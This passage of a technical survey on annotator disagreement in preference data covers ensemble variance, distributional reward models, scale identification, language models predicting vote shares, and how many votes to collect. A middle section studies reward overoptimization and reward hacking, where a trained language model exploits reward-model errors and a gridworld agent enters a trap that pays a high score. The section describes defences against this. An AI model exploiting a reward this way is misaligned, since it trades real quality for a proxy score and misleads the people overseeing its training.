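The population's vote variance is 0.24 in every row, however much data the team collects. As the data grows, mutual information approaches 0 in every row if the ensemble members can learn the pattern and training goes well. With 101 votes per label, the members end up agreeing that the longer answer is almost certain to win. They are right about the label, but two in five people still prefer the shorter answer.

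With majority-vote labels, adding annotators to each comparison makes the ensemble a worse guide to how people disagree, because the majority exaggerates a preference more as the panel grows. A single random vote per comparison preserves the split in preferences across many similar comparisons, as do soft labels. Models may still memorize the stored labels and become too confident if they train on too few similar comparisons or repeatedly on the same ones.

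Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested for this kind of mismatch on images. They trained eight vision models from three families and compared their predictions with annotators' votes. One dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 10,000 test photographs of things like deer, horses and trucks, each labeled by about 50 people. The other, FER+, has 3,572 test photographs of faces, on which up to ten people chose among eight emotions. Among the images that divided people, the models disagreed on only 21.6% in CIFAR-10H and 53.5% in FER+, and all eight chose the same category for the rest.

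The CIFAR-10H figure overstates the mismatch because Singh and Pakrashi count an image as dividing people if even one annotator dissents. If each of 51 annotators had a 1% chance of pressing the wrong key, about 40% of unambiguous images would count as dividing people. Most of the images that they counted this way did have low vote entropy.

The correlations between model uncertainty and vote entropy are more informative, because vote entropy distinguishes a lone dissenter from an even split. For single models, they ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Combining the eight models gave only a modest improvement. On FER+, the average entropy of their predictions correlated with the entropy of people's votes at 0.57, while conflict between their chosen categories correlated with it at 0.42. This order is expected from the decomposition, because mean entropy is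 the part meant to represent unpredictable labels.

Singh and Pakrashi note that the FER+ models were trained on majority labels and the CIFAR-10H models on single labels, and suggest that neither kind of label trains models to recognize ambiguity. The better match on FER+ doesn't show that majority labels help, because judging emotions is also more subjective than recognizing a truck. Results on images don't establish how reward models behave, but these eight models had different architectures, while the members of a reward ensemble often start from the same language model. There is therefore little reason to expect reward ensembles to reveal more of the disagreement among people.

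### Using an ensemble against reward overoptimization

Ensemble disagreement is better suited to the problem of reward overoptimization. Training a language model on a reward model's scores amounts to a search for responses that score well. Some of those responses are good, and others score well because the reward model overrates them. As the search continues, it finds more of the overrated responses, and eventually the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls.

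If several reward models make different mistakes, a response that one of them overrates will probably get a lower score from another. There are two common ways to use this. One gives each response the lowest score from any member. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average:

reward = r̄ − λs²

Here r̄ is the average score, s² is the variance of the scores, and λ controls the size of the penalty. Suppose five reward models give one response 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and another 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5. The second response has a higher average than the first (2.6 against 2.0) but a lower minimum (0 against 1.9). With λ at 0.5, its penalized score is also lower (0.88 against about 2.0). Both rules therefore favor the first response, on which the models agree.

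Thomas Coste and colleagues tested these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and measured how far the training reward drifted from it. In one test, they generated many answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. With 25% of the training labels corrupted, scoring by the ensemble's average led to overoptimization, but scoring by the minimum or with the variance penalty prevented it. When they instead trained a language model with reinforcement learning, both rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

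An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members make. If every reward model overrates a phrase, even the lowest of their scores is high and the variance between them is low, so the language model learns to use the phrase. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found several kinds of reward hacking (exploiting a reward's errors for a high score) that persisted for this reason. Ensembles whose members came from separately pretrained language models did better than those whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, but neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Pretraining several language models is also far more expensive than fine-tuning one several times.

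*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites Gleave and Irving's 2022 finding that ensemble uncertainty was only weakly related to a reward model's errors. They attributed this partly to the ensemble members being similar, because they were fine-tuned from the same language model.

Using the minimum can also be too cautious, because a good response gets a low reward if even one member underrates it. Yan and colleagues therefore use a weighted combination of the ordinary training objective under a main reward model and the same objective under whichever ensemble member rates the language model's behavior lowest. They argue that optimizing only for the worst case tends to produce mediocre behavior everywhere, and that the quality of the result depends heavily on choosing a sensible set of reward models.

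*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest of the rewards implied by several DPO models. It first subtracts each model's average reward on held-out responses to the same prompt, so that the rewards share a zero point. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing the various ensemble rules with a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores.

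Banerjee and colleagues keep the average score but multiply the penalty for moving away from the original model by the variance of the ensemble's scores. The language model can then change freely where the reward models agree but has to stay close to its original behavior where they don't. They trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small and old language model, with this method and 80 with the ordinary penalty, and scored the results with a larger reward model. With the ordinary penalty, 29% of the copies ended up worse than the original, compared with 5% with the new method. The average score barely changed, at 0.34 against 0.31, a difference well within chance. However, multiplying by the variance can also change the overall strength of the penalty, and a stronger penalty would make runs more alike even if the ensemble's disagreement carried no useful information.

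*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a model closer to its reference model while it trains on a fixed dataset can increase reward hacking when it later trains on its own new responses. The finding concerns conservative training in general more than ensemble penalties.

### Why neither measure can replace the other

Annotator variance would be a poor substitute for ensemble variance in these penalties. During reinforcement learning, the language model keeps producing responses that nobody has voted on, so another model would have to predict the votes, and it would make errors too. The responses that most need a penalty also may not divide annotators. If a language model learns to fill its answers with a phrase that the reward model overrates, every annotator might reject the result, which would make both the annotator variance and the penalty 0.

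Penalizing annotator disagreement would also penalize responses that the reward model scores correctly. If 60% of people prefer detailed answers, a reward model can predict that share exactly, yet the penalty would still steer the language model towards responses on which people agree. This might be useful for some products, but it would not correct errors in the reward.

Ensemble variance has the reverse problem as a measure of contested comparisons. It would flag the Superman answer and miss a necklace comparison on which all the models had learned to predict the majority. Yan and colleagues show that reward errors can occur without human disagreement, using a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses. The annotator always chose the right match, but the reward model still learned rewards far from the correct ones because the comparisons covered only some of the possible pairs and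 training introduced errors of its own.

Disagreement among people does add to a reward's uncertainty when there are few votes. In a second set of experiments, Banerjee and colleagues simulate the extreme case of a single vote. They ask a language model to stand in for a diverse population and give a range of scores for each text, with a wider range where people would disagree more. The training reward is a random number from that range, and the "true" reward is its midpoint. Each training reward is thus like the opinion of one random person, so the spread of opinion is a source of error. With a panel of 25, the variance of the average would be 4% of the variance among individuals. The penalty should shrink accordingly, even though people disagree as much as before.

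Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, puts both kinds of disagreement into one formula. The method scores each action available to a simulated agent as

score = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

where μ is the average of five estimates of the action's long-run value, σ_m is the standard deviation of those estimates, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the rewards that three annotators give it. Singha sets λ to 2 and both weights, α and β, to 0.5. An action with an average value of 4, a σ_m of 1 and a σ_h of 0.6 gets a score of 4/2.6, or about 1.5.

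In the main test, an agent on a grid should reach a goal worth 10 points. A trap on the way gives 4 points, but entering it counts against the true objective. An ordinary learning agent visited the trap 16.2 times on average. Discounting by model disagreement alone reduced this to 4 visits, discounting by annotator disagreement alone reduced it to 9, and using both reduced it to about 0.

The annotators are simulated, and their artificial annotations make the task much easier than it would be in practice. According to the paper's appendix, each annotator's reward is the true reward plus random noise. Two of the annotators are equally noisy everywhere. The third has a standard deviation of 0.2 on ordinary squares and 1.0 on trap squares, so the expected variance among the three is about eight times as high at a trap as elsewhere. The experiment in effect marks the trap with high disagreement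 and then shows that an agent can learn to avoid squares marked this way. Averaging the three rewards would also have revealed that the trap was bad, without any measure of disagreement.

The full method avoids the trap but does not seem to complete the task. Singha reports a true return of −4.0 for it, which is what an agent would get by wandering for all 40 permitted steps, at a penalty of 0.1 each, without reaching the goal. Singha also reports a gap of 3.2 between the observed and true returns, but by the paper's own definition, the listed returns of 9.1 and −4.0 give a gap of 13.1.

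Singha acknowledges that real feedback involves biases, fatigue and changing preferences, and that the method needs a test with people. The assumption that most needs testing is that rewards tend to be more wrong where annotators disagree more. This is plausible when annotators disagree because an answer is hard to check, but much less plausible when they disagree over length and format, which Zhang and colleagues found to be the source of many split votes. A fair test would have real annotators judge both responses that exploit a reward model and ordinary responses that divide opinion, and measure whether they disagree more on the first group.

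## Predicting disagreement before annotators have voted

A team that relies on votes to find contested comparisons has to pay for the votes first. It could instead buy several votes on some of its comparisons, train a model on the results, and use the model to predict how people would divide on the rest. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a model costs less than several votes on every comparison. Its usefulness depends on how well it separates contested comparisons from uncontested ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen contested comparison above a randomly chosen uncontested one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

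### Why a small reward margin is a poor guide

The margin between any reward model's scores for two responses is already a candidate predictor of disagreement. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 0 means an even split, so people should disagree most on the comparisons with the smallest margins.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained several reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, using the Bradley-Terry loss for some and training others to predict HelpSteer2's five-point scores directly. They trained each kind once on combined labels and once on every annotator's label. They also tested two larger ready-made reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and Nemotron (70 billion). The task was to find the comparisons that met their stricter definition, with a significant preference on each side. Ranking comparisons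 by how small the reward margin was gave AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.49, a little worse than guessing.

A margin of 0 could mean that two responses are equally good or that they divide annotators, but in practice reward models don't give divisive pairs small margins. In the model that predicted HelpSteer2 scores from combined labels, the average margin was 1.57 where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, 0.86 where most annotators called a tie, and 1.34 where annotators were strongly divided. Searching for small margins would therefore find the ties before the divisive pairs.

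Training on every vote doesn't fix the ranking. On MultiPref, it lowered the Bradley-Terry model's average confidence in the response it scored higher from 79% to 67% where annotators agreed on a preference, and from 66% to 58% where they agreed on a tie. The AUROC fell from 0.458 to 0.438.

### Giving each reward a mean and a spread

Zhang and colleagues' alternative is a distributional reward model, which predicts a distribution of scores for a response instead of one score. In their main version, the reward that a random annotator would give to response A follows a normal distribution with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A, and the model predicts both numbers. The difference between the two rewards, d = r_A − r_B, is then also normal, with

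mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

Here ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. If two answers are similar, an annotator who dislikes one will dislike the other, so the rewards rise and fall together and the difference between them varies little. Zhang and colleagues set ρ to the share of annotators who called the comparison a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1 that they tuned on separate data. They use ρ only in training, since nobody knows the share of ties before annotators vote.

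Fixed cut-points turn d into a vote. A value between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, anything from 1.5 up is a significant preference for A, and the negative side works the same way for B. The table gives the predicted votes for two comparisons in which both responses have the same mean and ρ is 0:

| Standard deviation of each reward | Significantly A | Slightly A | Tie | Slightly B | Significantly B |
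|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 12% | 76% | 12% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 17% | 19% | 17% | 24% |

A Bradley-Terry model represents both rows as a margin of 0. The correlation matters when a divisive prompt gets two similar answers. If three of four annotators call a tie and the constant is 1, ρ is 0.75, and the predicted share of ties in the second row rises from 19% to 36%. The model can therefore fit many ties without predicting that people agree about each answer.

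The training loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted vote shares q are from the observed shares v:

loss = Σ v_k log(v_k / q_k), summed over the five possible votes k

Suppose two annotators significantly prefer A and two significantly prefer B. The first row of the table gives almost no probability to either vote, which would make the loss enormous, so Zhang and colleagues add 0.05 to every predicted probability and rescale. The loss is then 2.5 for the first row and 0.8 for the second, and training pushes the standard deviations up. The Bradley-Terry loss on an even split is 0.69 for both. (These figures use the normal curve. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the logistic function, which made training more stable.)

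To rank comparisons, they compute

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

and treat low values as a sign of disagreement, with λ tuned on 500 other comparisons. With λ at 1, the rows of the table score −0.6 and −3. The five predicted probabilities would allow a more direct score. In the second row, for example, the chance that four annotators include at least one significant preference on each side is 41%, and that is exactly the event the detector is supposed to predict.

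Their other distributional model works only on HelpSteer2, where annotators scored each response separately. It predicts the share of annotators who would give a response each score from 1 to 5, again with a KL loss. The response with the higher average predicted score counts as better. They measure disagreement by multiplying the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s. Twice this product is the chance that, of two random annotators, one gives the lowest score and the other the highest. The product misses milder splits, because it is 0 for a response that half of people score 2 and half score 4. It also measures disagreement about a single response, which need not mean disagreement about which response is better. If a strict annotator scores two responses 1 and 2 and a generous one scores them 4 and 5, their scores differ widely but they prefer the same response.

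### How useful the detection scores are

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, KL loss | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five-class | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Accuracy here is how often a model's preferred response matches an individual annotator's choice. The earlier method, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, treats the two rewards as independent and ignores both ties and strength of preference. The newer mean-and-variance model predicts winners as well as Bradley-Terry does, so it adds information about disagreement with no visible loss of accuracy. The five-class model is about two points less accurate.

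An AUROC of 0.615 is a weak signal. If the detection scores of contested and other comparisons follow bell curves of equal width, the highest-ranked tenth of MultiPref comparisons would include about 18% of the contested ones, compared with 10% for a random tenth. Under the same assumption, the five-class model's AUROC of 0.648 would put about 20% of HelpSteer2's contested comparisons in the top tenth. Either signal could help a team decide where to collect a few extra votes, since a false alarm wastes only a vote, but both seem much too weak to justify deleting comparisons or changing their labels.

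The scores are also imprecise. Few of the comparisons in each test set are contested, so an AUROC near 0.6 has a margin of error of roughly 0.07 to 0.08. The advantage over the earlier method on HelpSteer2 (0.582 against 0.573) is well within that margin.

Zhang and colleagues don't discuss a simpler method, which is to flag large margins from a single-score reward model. Nemotron's AUROC of 0.400 on MultiPref came from flagging small margins, so flagging large ones would have scored 0.600, almost as much as the mean-and-variance model. Picking the direction after seeing the results makes this rule look better than it is, and with the other single-score models it would have reached only 0.51 to 0.56. Still, a team that builds a distributional model should check that it predicts disagreement better than large margins from a reward model the team already has.

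Part of the shortfall comes from the votes rather than the models, because four votes are a noisy test of whether a population is divided. Suppose 20% of comparisons resemble the second row of the cut-point table, with a 41% chance of producing a strongly split panel, and the rest have a 4% chance. About 11% of panels would then be strongly split, the share Zhang and colleagues report for MultiPref as a whole. A detector that perfectly identified that 20% of comparisons would still have an AUROC of only 0.79 for predicting strongly split panels. The right target for these models is therefore well below 1 but well above 0.6.

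### Why a vote for A or B can't fix the spread

The earlier method has a deeper problem than its low scores. With independent rewards, and without ties or strengths, the probability of a vote for A is

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Multiply both means and both standard deviations by the same positive number c. The numerator grows by a factor of c, the denominator does too, and the probability stays the same. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that the votes can't determine this factor for a dataset, nor a constant added to all the means. Statisticians say that such a model is not identified.

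Finding contested comparisons is harder still, because the unknown scale c can differ from prompt to prompt. Preference data compare responses to the same prompt, so nothing links the scale on one prompt to the scale on another. Suppose there are two prompts with two responses each. The original model gives the responses to the first prompt means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1, and the responses to the second prompt means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 2. A rescaled model is identical on the second prompt but multiplies the means and standard deviations on the first by 4. Both models predict a 76% vote for the better response on both prompts. But the second prompt is more divisive under the original model, and the first is more divisive under the rescaled one. No number of votes for A or B can show which model is right.

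The factor c also multiplies the detection score, since |cμ_A − cμ_B| − λ(cσ_A + cσ_B) is c times the original score. The sign of the score doesn't change, but its size is arbitrary, and a ranking across prompts depends on the size.

More responses per prompt would partly determine the means and standard deviations. A prompt with k responses has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own vote share, and 2k means and standard deviations. Vote shares can't determine the scale or the added constant, which leaves 2k − 2 unknowns. Two responses give one vote share for two unknowns, and three give three for four. Four or more responses give enough vote shares, but these show only which answers to that prompt are more divisive than others. A neural network that shares its parameters across prompts will settle on a scale for each prompt, but that scale comes from the network and its training, not from the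 annotators.

The main attraction of Zhang and colleagues' cut-points is that graded votes solve the scale problem. If the means and standard deviations in the divisive example doubled, the predicted share of ties would fall from 19% to 9% and no longer match the recorded share. This works only to the extent that annotators mean the same thing by "significantly better" on every prompt. If people use the phrase more freely about poems than about code, poems will look more divisive than they are. Zhang and colleagues changed several things at once, so their results don't show how much of the improvement over the earlier method comes from the cut-points.

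### Fixing the scale with two quality thresholds

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with judgments of single responses. Choose two quality thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, which might stand for "acceptable" and "excellent". Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the response's quality, in the eyes of a random person, reaches each one. Under the normal model

q₁ = Φ((μ − τ₁)/σ) and q₂ = Φ((μ − τ₂)/σ)

Write z₁ and z₂ for the values whose Φ is q₁ and q₂. Two equations in two unknowns then give

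σ = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

We can set the thresholds at −1 and 1. If 84% of people find a response acceptable and 16% find it excellent, z₁ is 1, z₂ is −1, and the response has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. The standard deviations can be compared across prompts because the thresholds are the same for every prompt.

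Fang and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence in training by adding two losses. The first compares the predicted vote with the soft label. The second, with a weight of 0.1, compares the predicted probabilities of "below both thresholds", "between them" and "above both" with the response's actual class, which they call its anchor label. They also prove that the estimates of the mean and spread converge on the true values as the data grow, at a rate that depends on the size of the smaller dataset. In a simulation where the anchor labels came from the true distributions, the model recovered both the mean and the spread, and it still did better than the unanchored version when up to 40% of those labels were wrong.

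Real preference datasets mostly lack such labels, so they made their own. One set came from a newer Skywork reward model and two from DeepSeek language models, which graded each response on six qualities such as accuracy and completeness. The thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of the resulting scores. The table shows how often reward models trained on MultiPref preferred the right response in two standard tests:

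| Test and model size | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | Mean and variance, no anchors | With anchors (range over three sources) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1 billion parameters | 44.7% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| RewardBench, 8 billion | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| PPE-P, 1 billion | 55.6% | 56.8% | 55.7–56.8% |
| PPE-P, 8 billion | 60.4% | 60.9% | 60.5–61.3% |

The anchors help a lot on one test but hardly at all on the other. The 8-billion-parameter models trained on HelpSteer2 also scored similarly on RewardBench, with 88.2% without anchors and 87.6% to 88.8% with them.

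Identification may not explain the gains. The anchor labels add information from strong judges, and the Skywork model that supplied one set scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself. A Bradley-Terry model given the same labels might also have improved, but the comparison doesn't include one. Copying the judges can't fully explain the gains, though, because the large model with anchors from DeepSeek's smaller judge scored 83.1%, slightly above the judge's own 81.7%.

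A more serious worry for anyone looking for contested comparisons is that the learned spread, σ, may not reflect disagreement among people. The algebra requires the proportion of people who would find a response acceptable, but a reward model or a single language-model judge gives each response only one label, so the anchors contain no disagreement among people. A large σ may then mean only that the judge's grade was hard to predict. Data preparation also removed every comparison whose votes balanced exactly, which discarded 2–2 splits between strong opinions along with sets of four ties. In one of the four datasets, PersonalLLM, the "annotators" are ten reward models.

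Fang and colleagues evaluate accuracy, calibration and the quality of language models tuned on the rewards, but don't test whether σ identifies comparisons that divide people. One of their results suggests that σ instead marks overrated answers, as ensemble disagreement does. When they used the rewards to choose the best of up to 64 answers, subtracting a multiple of σ from the mean led to better choices, as judged by a larger reward model. That is useful against reward overoptimization, but a team that wants to find contested comparisons would do better to collect the two quality judgments from several people per response and apply the same equations to those.

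### Asking a language model how people would vote

A general-purpose language model is trained on a lot of text about what people like and argue over, so a team could ask it what share of annotators would prefer each response. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with models of 8 to 671 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 preferences, hate speech, and three questions about the emotions in online posts. The prompts included the annotators' guidelines and told the model to consider possible disagreement.

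Some prompts asked a model for the proportion directly, while others asked it ten times for the most likely human label and counted the answers. In 95% of 120 matched tests, asking directly gave predicted variances that correlated better with the human variance p(1 − p) than counting did. Counting can miss disagreement because a model that expects a 60–40 split should name the majority's label all ten times.

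Even the better method did poorly on preferences. On HelpSteer2, the correlation averaged 0.14 when the models answered immediately and 0.18 when they reasoned step by step first, and the best single result was 0.23. Two small models that Ni and colleagues fine-tuned on thousands of human vote shares did worse, with correlations of 0.00 and 0.02. On hate speech, the same two models reached 0.43 and 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best language model.

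The choice of test items probably explains some of this gap. Ni and colleagues kept only items with more than three annotations, to reduce noise. But HelpSteer2 added a fourth and fifth annotator mainly when the first three scores were far apart, so the filter would have removed most of the comparisons on which people readily agreed. Disagreement is harder to predict in a sample where nearly every item caused some. Small panels also limit the correlation because, as Kohli's sentence data showed, a few votes measure disagreement only roughly. Even perfect predictions of disagreement in the whole population wouldn't produce a correlation near 1.

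The paper's best-known claim is that long reasoning makes predictions worse. The paper compares ordinary chat models with related reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On items where people were closely divided, the reasoning models predicted the vote shares less accurately than the chat models in 82% of matched tests. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and found that in 85% of cases the reasoning models' outputs treated the guidelines as something everyone would apply the same way, while the chat models' outputs took people's different backgrounds into account.

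That test is flawed, however, because it includes only items where the minority's share is between a third and a half, so a program that always answers "50%" would never be off by more than 0.17. On HelpSteer2 the language models' average errors ran from 0.20 to 0.29, and the best single result was 0.18, so all of them did worse than the constant answer. The result shows that reasoning models give more lopsided predictions, which is a fault when every item is nearly even. On randomly chosen items, where a detector has to tell contested items from uncontested ones, the two kinds of model didn't differ significantly in how well their variances tracked people's. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may perform differently.

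### Training a language model to match vote shares

Training on annotators' votes can improve a language model's stated confidence, at least on the task that supplied the votes. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to label texts for sarcasm, positive or negative emotion, and offensiveness, and to give an explanation and a confidence with each label. Each text had three to six annotators.

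The first stage is supervised training on labels, confidence levels and explanations that GPT-4o wrote after seeing the human votes. The weight on the label grows with agreement, from 0.2 for a 3–2 vote to 0.6 for a unanimous one, and the weight on the explanation shrinks. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same text, and training favors the ones with above-average rewards. Part of the reward is for the explanation, and the rest is 1 minus the distance between the vote share implied by the model's answer and the real one. If three of five people call a post offensive, "offensive, 90% confident" scores 0.7 on this second part. "Not offensive, 55% confident" implies that 45% would call it offensive, so it scores 0.85 even though its label is wrong.

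On sarcasm, the Llama model's average error in the vote share was 0.39 before training and 0.31 after training on majority labels. Training it to give explanations and confidence levels as well cut the error to 0.13, and the full method reached 0.126. So most of the improvement came from adding confidence to the training targets. Accuracy hardly changed, from 85.1% with majority-label training to 85.6% with the full method.

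Lu and colleagues also report correlations as high as 0.79, but these aren't comparable to the much lower figures from Ni and colleagues. They compare the predicted and actual share of votes for each label, so correctly predicting the majority label raises the score. A model that always gave the majority label 80% would score well, but its predicted variance would be 0.16 for every text, so it couldn't identify the contested ones.

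Tests on unfamiliar tasks suggest that much of the improvement is of this general kind. Without any training, the other model, Qwen-3, had an error of 0.42 and a correlation of 0.34 on sarcasm. After the full training on offensive posts, its error on sarcasm fell to 0.26, but the correlation was almost unchanged at 0.35. After training on sarcasm itself, the error was 0.15 and the correlation was 0.70. The model seems to have learned from the offensive posts to make less confident predictions in general, but to have needed votes on sarcasm to learn which remarks people read differently. A team working on chatbot preferences will probably need votes on those preferences too.

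### Disagreement among different language models

A team can have several models label the same item and check whether their labels differ, instead of asking one model to predict a split. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, applied this idea to classification tasks from 14 published studies in political science, with 100 texts from each. Thirteen language models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labeled the texts under the same written rules as the three authors and 165 crowd workers.

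The models disagreed with one another mainly on texts that also divided the authors. Recent models agreed with the authors about as often as the authors agreed with one another, and more often than the crowd workers did. When the researchers clarified vague rules, agreement rose among people and between people and models, which suggests that ambiguous texts and rules are difficult for both. Nakamura and colleagues propose sending the texts on which models differ to human reviewers. The human standard is narrow, since three doctoral students in the same field probably read political texts more alike than the public would.

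These findings are compatible with Singh and Pakrashi's image experiments, in which eight vision models often agreed on pictures that divided people. Suppose 200 of 1,000 texts divide people, and models disagree on 60 of those and on 40 of the other 800. The models then disagree six times as often on the contested texts as on the rest. Most of the texts they disagree on are contested, but they agree on 140 of the 200 contested texts. A text on which models disagree is therefore worth following up, but their agreement is only weak evidence that people will agree.

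The method probably transfers better to some causes of disagreement than to others. A prompt with two readings could divide models much as an unclear coding rule does. Differences in taste may be harder to detect, because language models may share a preference on which people differ. Jha found that three language models all sided with crowd workers more often than with experts. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to judge MultiPref comparisons with ties allowed, and it picked a winner in 73.8% of those that divided annotators and 73.1% of those that didn't. If other models prefer the same responses, adding them to the panel will not reveal that annotators disagree.

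A team can test how well disagreement between models predicts disagreement between annotators on its own data. To do this, it collects votes on the comparisons the models disagree about and on a random sample of those they agree about. The first set shows how often annotators also disagree when the models do. The team needs the random sample to estimate how many contested comparisons the models miss.

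## Deciding whether to collect another vote on the same comparison

Once a comparison has a few votes, a team can pay for more, move on, or conclude that the annotators' instructions are at fault. How many votes the team needs depends on whether it wants to know which response most annotators prefer or how large that majority is, and the two often take very different numbers of votes.

### Picking the winner and measuring the split

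A is the majority's choice if p is above 0.5. If every value of p from 0 to 1 starts out equally likely, as in the Beta estimates above, the probability that A is the majority's choice after three votes for A and none for B is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 0.94. After two votes for A and one for B, it is only 0.69. The last column of the table gives the probability that the comparison is contested, which here means that at least 30% of the population prefers each response.

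| Votes | Leading response is the majority's choice | At least 30% prefer each response |
|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 3–0 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| 3–2 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 4–1 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| 10–10 | no leader | 0.95 |

A team that only wants the winner has little reason to continue at 3–0, because A would still lead 3–2 if the next two votes both went to B. At 2–1, one more vote can't improve the choice either, because it can at most produce a tie. Two more votes can reverse the lead, and on average they raise the probability of picking the majority's choice from 0.69 to 0.75, so it makes sense to collect these votes in pairs.

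If the team wants the vote share, 3–0 is a much less natural place to stop. With n votes so far and an estimated share of m, the next vote reduces the variance of the estimate by an average of

m(1 − m) / (n + 3)²

Starting from a uniform prior on the share of annotators who prefer a given option, one more vote reduces the variance of the estimated share by an expected 0.0067 when the votes stand at 2–1 and 0.0044 when they stand at 3–0. The expected reduction is therefore two-thirds as large for the unanimous comparison. At 10–10 it is 0.0005, about a fourteenth of its value at 2–1.

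At 10–10, the goal of estimating p favors stopping, while the goal of finding the winner favors collecting more votes. There is a 95% probability that p lies between 0.30 and 0.70, so further votes would mostly confirm that annotators are split, and halving that range would take about 70 more. But the winner is as uncertain as it was before anyone voted, so a rule that collects votes until one response is clearly ahead would keep collecting them.

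### How many votes certainty takes

The cost of settling on a winner depends on how far p is from 0.5. For a 95% confidence interval around the observed share to just exclude 50%, the team needs roughly

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

Replacing (p − 0.5) with 0.1 gives the number needed to estimate the share to within 10 percentage points.

| True share for A | Votes to settle the winner | Votes to estimate the share within 10 points |
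|---|---|---|
| 55% | 380 | 95 |
| 60% | 92 | 92 |
| 70% | 20 | 81 |
| 80% | 7 | 61 |
| 90% | about 5 | 35 |

(The formula gives 2 votes for the last winner, but it is unreliable for such small numbers. Under the flat starting distribution, five unanimous votes reach the same standard.)

Even with 380 votes on a 55–45 comparison, the observed share will miss the threshold about half the time. The team would need about 780 votes for an 80% chance of a clear result. Paying for that many would gain very little, because a wrong label on this comparison would match the preference of 45% of people instead of 55%. It seems better to set a limit in advance and record the comparison as contested if it reaches that limit without a clear result.

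The numbers in the last column are also far higher than the three to five votes that preference datasets usually collect. This matters less for training a reward model, because the model learns from many similar comparisons and their errors partly cancel. A precise share for an individual comparison is more useful in a test set, such as one used to check whether a model can predict disagreement.

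### Repeated votes when one answer is correct

Much of the research on repeated labeling is about finding the winning label, on the assumption that it is correct. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, ranked items by the probability that the leading label is wrong, using the same flat starting distribution. An item with a 2–1 vote scores 0.31 and one with a 3–0 vote scores 0.06, so the 2–1 item gets the next votes.

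They warn against ranking by vote entropy, which looks like a natural alternative. Three matching votes have an entropy of 0 but can easily be wrong, while a vote of 600 to 400 has an entropy of 0.97 bits even though the majority is beyond doubt. In their experiment, selecting by entropy put most of the votes into a small set of items and never returned to items whose first few votes agreed on the wrong answer. In the long run, it produced worse labels than giving every item the same number of votes.

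Sheng and colleagues also asked whether a model trained on the labels so far could tell which items needed attention. They averaged the predictions of ten models and scored each item by how close the average came to 50%, from 0 for a certain prediction to 0.5 for an even one. Their combined score is

√(label uncertainty × model uncertainty)

A 2–1 item on which the models average 90% for one label scores √(0.31 × 0.1), or 0.18. A 3–0 item on which the models are evenly divided gets the same score, from √(0.06 × 0.5). An item ranks near the top only if both the votes and the models leave its label in doubt.

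They tested the rules on 12 standard datasets, starting with three votes per item and adding two at a time. Average accuracy was 73.7% when every item got the same number of votes, 76.4% when they selected items for more votes using the existing votes alone, 78.8% using the models alone and 79.5% using the combined score. Selecting by the combined score beat equal numbers of votes on every dataset, while selecting by the models alone did worse than equal numbers on two.

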